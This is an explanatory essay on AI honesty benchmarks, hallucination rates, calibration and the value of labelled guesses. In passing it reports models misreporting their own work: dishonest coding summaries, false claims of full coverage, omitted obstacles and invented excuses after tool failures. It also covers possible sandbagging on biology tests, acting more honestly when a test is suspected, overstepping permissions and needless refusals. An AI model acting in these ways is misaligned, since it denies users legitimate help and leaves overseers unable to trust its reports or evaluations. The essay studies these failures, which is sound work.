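1. The index is accuracy minus errors, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all the questions wrongly.
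2. It failed to answer 100 − 68 = 32% of the questions correctly.
3. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or about 69%.
4. The remaining 10% were questions it declined or answered only in part.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy *a* satisfies *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, so *a* is about 59%. The results in the table are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

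| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but it rarely declined a question it couldn't answer. Leaving partial answers aside, about 24% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini's. Which model is more useful depends on the penalty for an error. With these answers, Fable 5.1 scores higher only if an error loses less than about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2, although either model might answer differently if told the penalty.

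An update can also raise accuracy without making a model more reliable. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%.

These rates imply that errors rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The newer model gained 1.8 points from additional right answers and lost 1.8 points for additional wrong ones, so the index did not change. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the newer model would have scored −4.2 and its predecessor −0.6.

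The scores partly reflect answers from a model other than the one named, because Anthropic's software passes some requests it flags as risky to an older Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its full benchmark set, mostly on scientific questions, including some in AA-Omniscience.

Developers could train on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published, which made up 10% of the original set, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the scores. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in the new version had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

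### Why a lower hallucination rate isn't always better

Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined or admitted ignorance. That description is too strong, because answering can be the best decision even when the answer turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them, 60% on another 30, and 20% on the last 20. The table compares two thresholds.

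| The agent answers when its confidence is above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 17 | 20 | 46 | 46% |
| 75% | 45 | 5 | 50 | 40 | 9% |

The lower threshold produces the better index but a hallucination rate five times as high. The agent's knowledge, calibration and honesty are the same in both rows. A high hallucination rate alone therefore does not show that a model is dishonest, or even that it misjudges its own uncertainty.

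A model can also lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers it knows. Fable 5.1 answered 68 of every 100 questions correctly. If it had declined 18 of those, it would have had 50 right, 22 wrong and 28 declined or partial. Its hallucination rate would have fallen from 69% to 44% (22/(22 + 28)) with the same number of errors, but its index score would have dropped from 46 to 28.

For similar reasons, the model with the lowest rate may not be very useful. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions.

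Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%. Its index was no higher than the third-place score of 46, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. It therefore declined, or only partly answered, at least about half of the questions. That could suit someone checking an elevator's weight limit but frustrate someone who wants ideas to look into.

### How quickly a model's caution can change

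When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was added soon afterwards and took first place on the index with a score of 13. The model got 53% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Within a year, the two companies had moved in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when it was unsure, and that its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%. Fable 5.1's rate was even higher, while Google's newer models had some of the lowest rates.

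Gemini's improvement can't have come only from a stricter threshold for answering. Gemini 3 Pro's figures imply that it answered about 41% of all the questions wrongly, compared with about 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Declining more questions would have removed many of those errors, but also some right answers. Instead, accuracy rose from 53% to about 59% on a harder set of questions. The newer model must know more, judge its own answers better, or both. The benchmark can't show which because it doesn't record models' confidence in their answers.

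### What developers measure themselves

Developers publish their own honesty results, mostly in the system cards for new models. The figures are hard to compare, partly because a hallucination rate can be calculated with different denominators. Fable 5.1 made 22 errors per 100 questions, which gives a rate of 22% of all questions, about 24% of right and wrong answers combined, or 69% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

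The hallucination rates in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra changed on the day the model launched in September 2026. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the rate listed for Astra fell from 4.2% to 2% between the afternoon and the early evening. The rate listed for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%.

| Version of the announcement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
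|---|---|---|---|
| Early copies | 12.2% | 4.2% | 66% |
| Copy from 5:20 p.m. | 9.4% | 2% | 79% |

OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Both versions show a large improvement. But a revision within hours halved the rate, which is a reason to give little weight to a difference of one or two points between different companies' models.

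Besides factual questions, the Mythos Preview card covers what Anthropic calls input hallucinations, which concern material supplied to the model, and tests of whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. According to hugobowne's summary, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure.

A model that resists pressure isn't necessarily well calibrated, since an overconfident model may stick to a wrong answer. A model can also abandon a fact it has learned when a user objects, as many of Wu's models abandoned their choices.

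Anthropic measured how often its models summarized their coding work dishonestly. The rate was 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an account of the system card by the consultancy Digital Applied.

That is a very large improvement, but it doesn't carry over to every kind of report. Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench reviews. The model may have learned to describe code changes accurately without learning to keep track of what it hasn't read. A manager should look for a test that resembles the work the agent will do.

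OpenAI also tests models' factual errors separately from their reports about their own work. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has one section on hallucinations and others on deceptive interactions with users, "blocker deception" and a broken search tool. Separate tests matter because a model can improve in one area and get worse in the other.

This seems to have happened with the GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The Polish outlet Geekweek reports in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest* that the version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations hallucinates much less. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both agent models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

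An agent that knows it has run into an obstacle needs to mention it. It doesn't need better calibration or an option to say "I don't know". More training on trivia questions would probably not fix a failure to mention the obstacle, because the agent isn't unsure about it.

These problems can affect whether a company releases a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done", as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, put it in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The other reason was that the model did not stay well enough within its instructions and permissions.

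Jain described a trade-off between staying within those limits and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that keeps working past obstacles has more chances to exceed its permission and to misdescribe what it did than one that gives up at the first obstacle. Honesty scores for persistent and lazy agents are therefore hard to compare unless the tester also records how much work each completed.

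A model may notice that it is being tested, which is a weakness of all these tests. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model reports more honestly when it suspects a test, its system card will make it look more honest than it is in use.

### Feigned ignorance

An agent that says "I don't know" about something it knows is making a false statement about itself. Most abstention benchmarks can't detect this, because they give the same score to real and feigned ignorance.

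The usual concern is sandbagging, in which a model might avoid restrictions from its developer by seeming to know less about dangerous subjects than it does. In thezvi's account, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, although it was more capable in other areas. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Thezvi's best guess is that the model recognized OpenAI's tests and was less inclined to do well on them, whether or not it made anything like a conscious choice.

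The evidence for that is weak. The evaluators used different tests, another outside group found both gains and losses, and training often makes a model worse at some tasks while improving it at others. A lower score alone doesn't show whether a model is hiding knowledge or lacks it.

A better test would change the model's reason for hiding the answer while keeping the question the same. Building on Ren and colleagues' definition of belief, a tester could first ask for the fact in several neutral ways. If the model gives the same right answer nearly every time, the tester asks again in a setting where a right answer would lead to a restriction. If the model now says "I don't know", it is probably feigning ignorance. If its neutral answers were inconsistent, its "I don't know" is more believable. The tester should also ask harmless questions in the second setting, to check whether the unfamiliar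 wording makes the model worse at recall in general.

An agent can withhold an answer without pretending not to know it. For example, a company may have good reasons to stop its customer-service agent from revealing a confidential discount. If a customer asks about it, the agent can say, "I can't discuss that." Saying "I don't know of any discount" would withhold the same information but deceive the customer.

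An invented excuse, like the unfaithful refusals that Sethi and colleagues found after tool failures, is another false way of declining. It misleads the customer about what to do next. If a balance lookup fails and the agent says it can't see balances, the customer will probably give up, whereas a customer told about the failure could try again in a minute. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent withheld a figure would count both replies as successes.

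### The cost of declining, and the case for a labelled guess

Honest abstention has drawbacks too, because users lose every right answer the agent withholds and may stop asking. Refusals show a similar pattern, although refusing a risky request differs from admitting ignorance. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates much less than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that, in coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 is much better at refusing malicious requests but refuses more legitimate ones. Geekweek mentions a slight rise in needless refusals for GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT.

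The agent can often avoid choosing between answering and declining by giving its best guess and honestly stating its confidence. Suppose it is 60% sure that a project is on schedule, and its confidence is well calibrated. Two managers ask about the project, and a right answer is worth 1 point to each. One wants a rough summary and would lose 1 point from a wrong answer. The other is about to cancel a contract based on the answer and would lose 9. The table shows the average result for each manager.

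| The agent's reply | Rough summary | Cancelling the contract |
|---|---|---|
| "The project is on schedule." | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 |
| "It's probably on schedule, but I'm only 60% sure." | 0.2 | 0 |

The labelled guess does best because each manager can apply their own confidence threshold. The manager writing a summary uses the guess, and the manager with the contract ignores it or checks it. The agent doesn't need to know how much an error would harm either of them.

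Labelling a guess works only if the label is accurate. If the overconfident agent says it is 95% sure when its true chance of being right is 60%, the second manager will go ahead and lose 3 points on average. The bluffing agent causes the same loss by misreporting an accurate estimate. A labelled guess therefore requires both calibration and honesty, whereas a plain "I don't know" doesn't require the agent to give a numerical confidence.

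A confidence label also helps only if people act on it. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate after reading a model's explanations, so a persuasive argument for a guess could easily outweigh the words "I'm only 60% sure". An agent could reduce this risk by stating its doubt first and saying what would settle the question: "I haven't opened the latest schedule. The March version suggests that the project is on time."

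Benchmarks give developers little reason to train models to label their guesses. AA-Omniscience has no separate score for an answer labelled as a guess, so a model gains nothing by accurately stating that it is 60% confident. A proper scoring rule like the Brier score would reward accurate confidence, but the benchmark would have to ask for a probability with every answer.

Confidence labels can also get lost when another program uses the agent's output. If one agent writes "probably on schedule" and a second copies only "on schedule" into a spreadsheet, the manager will take an estimate for a fact. Recording confidence in its own column would preserve it and let the software hold back any entry below the manager's threshold.
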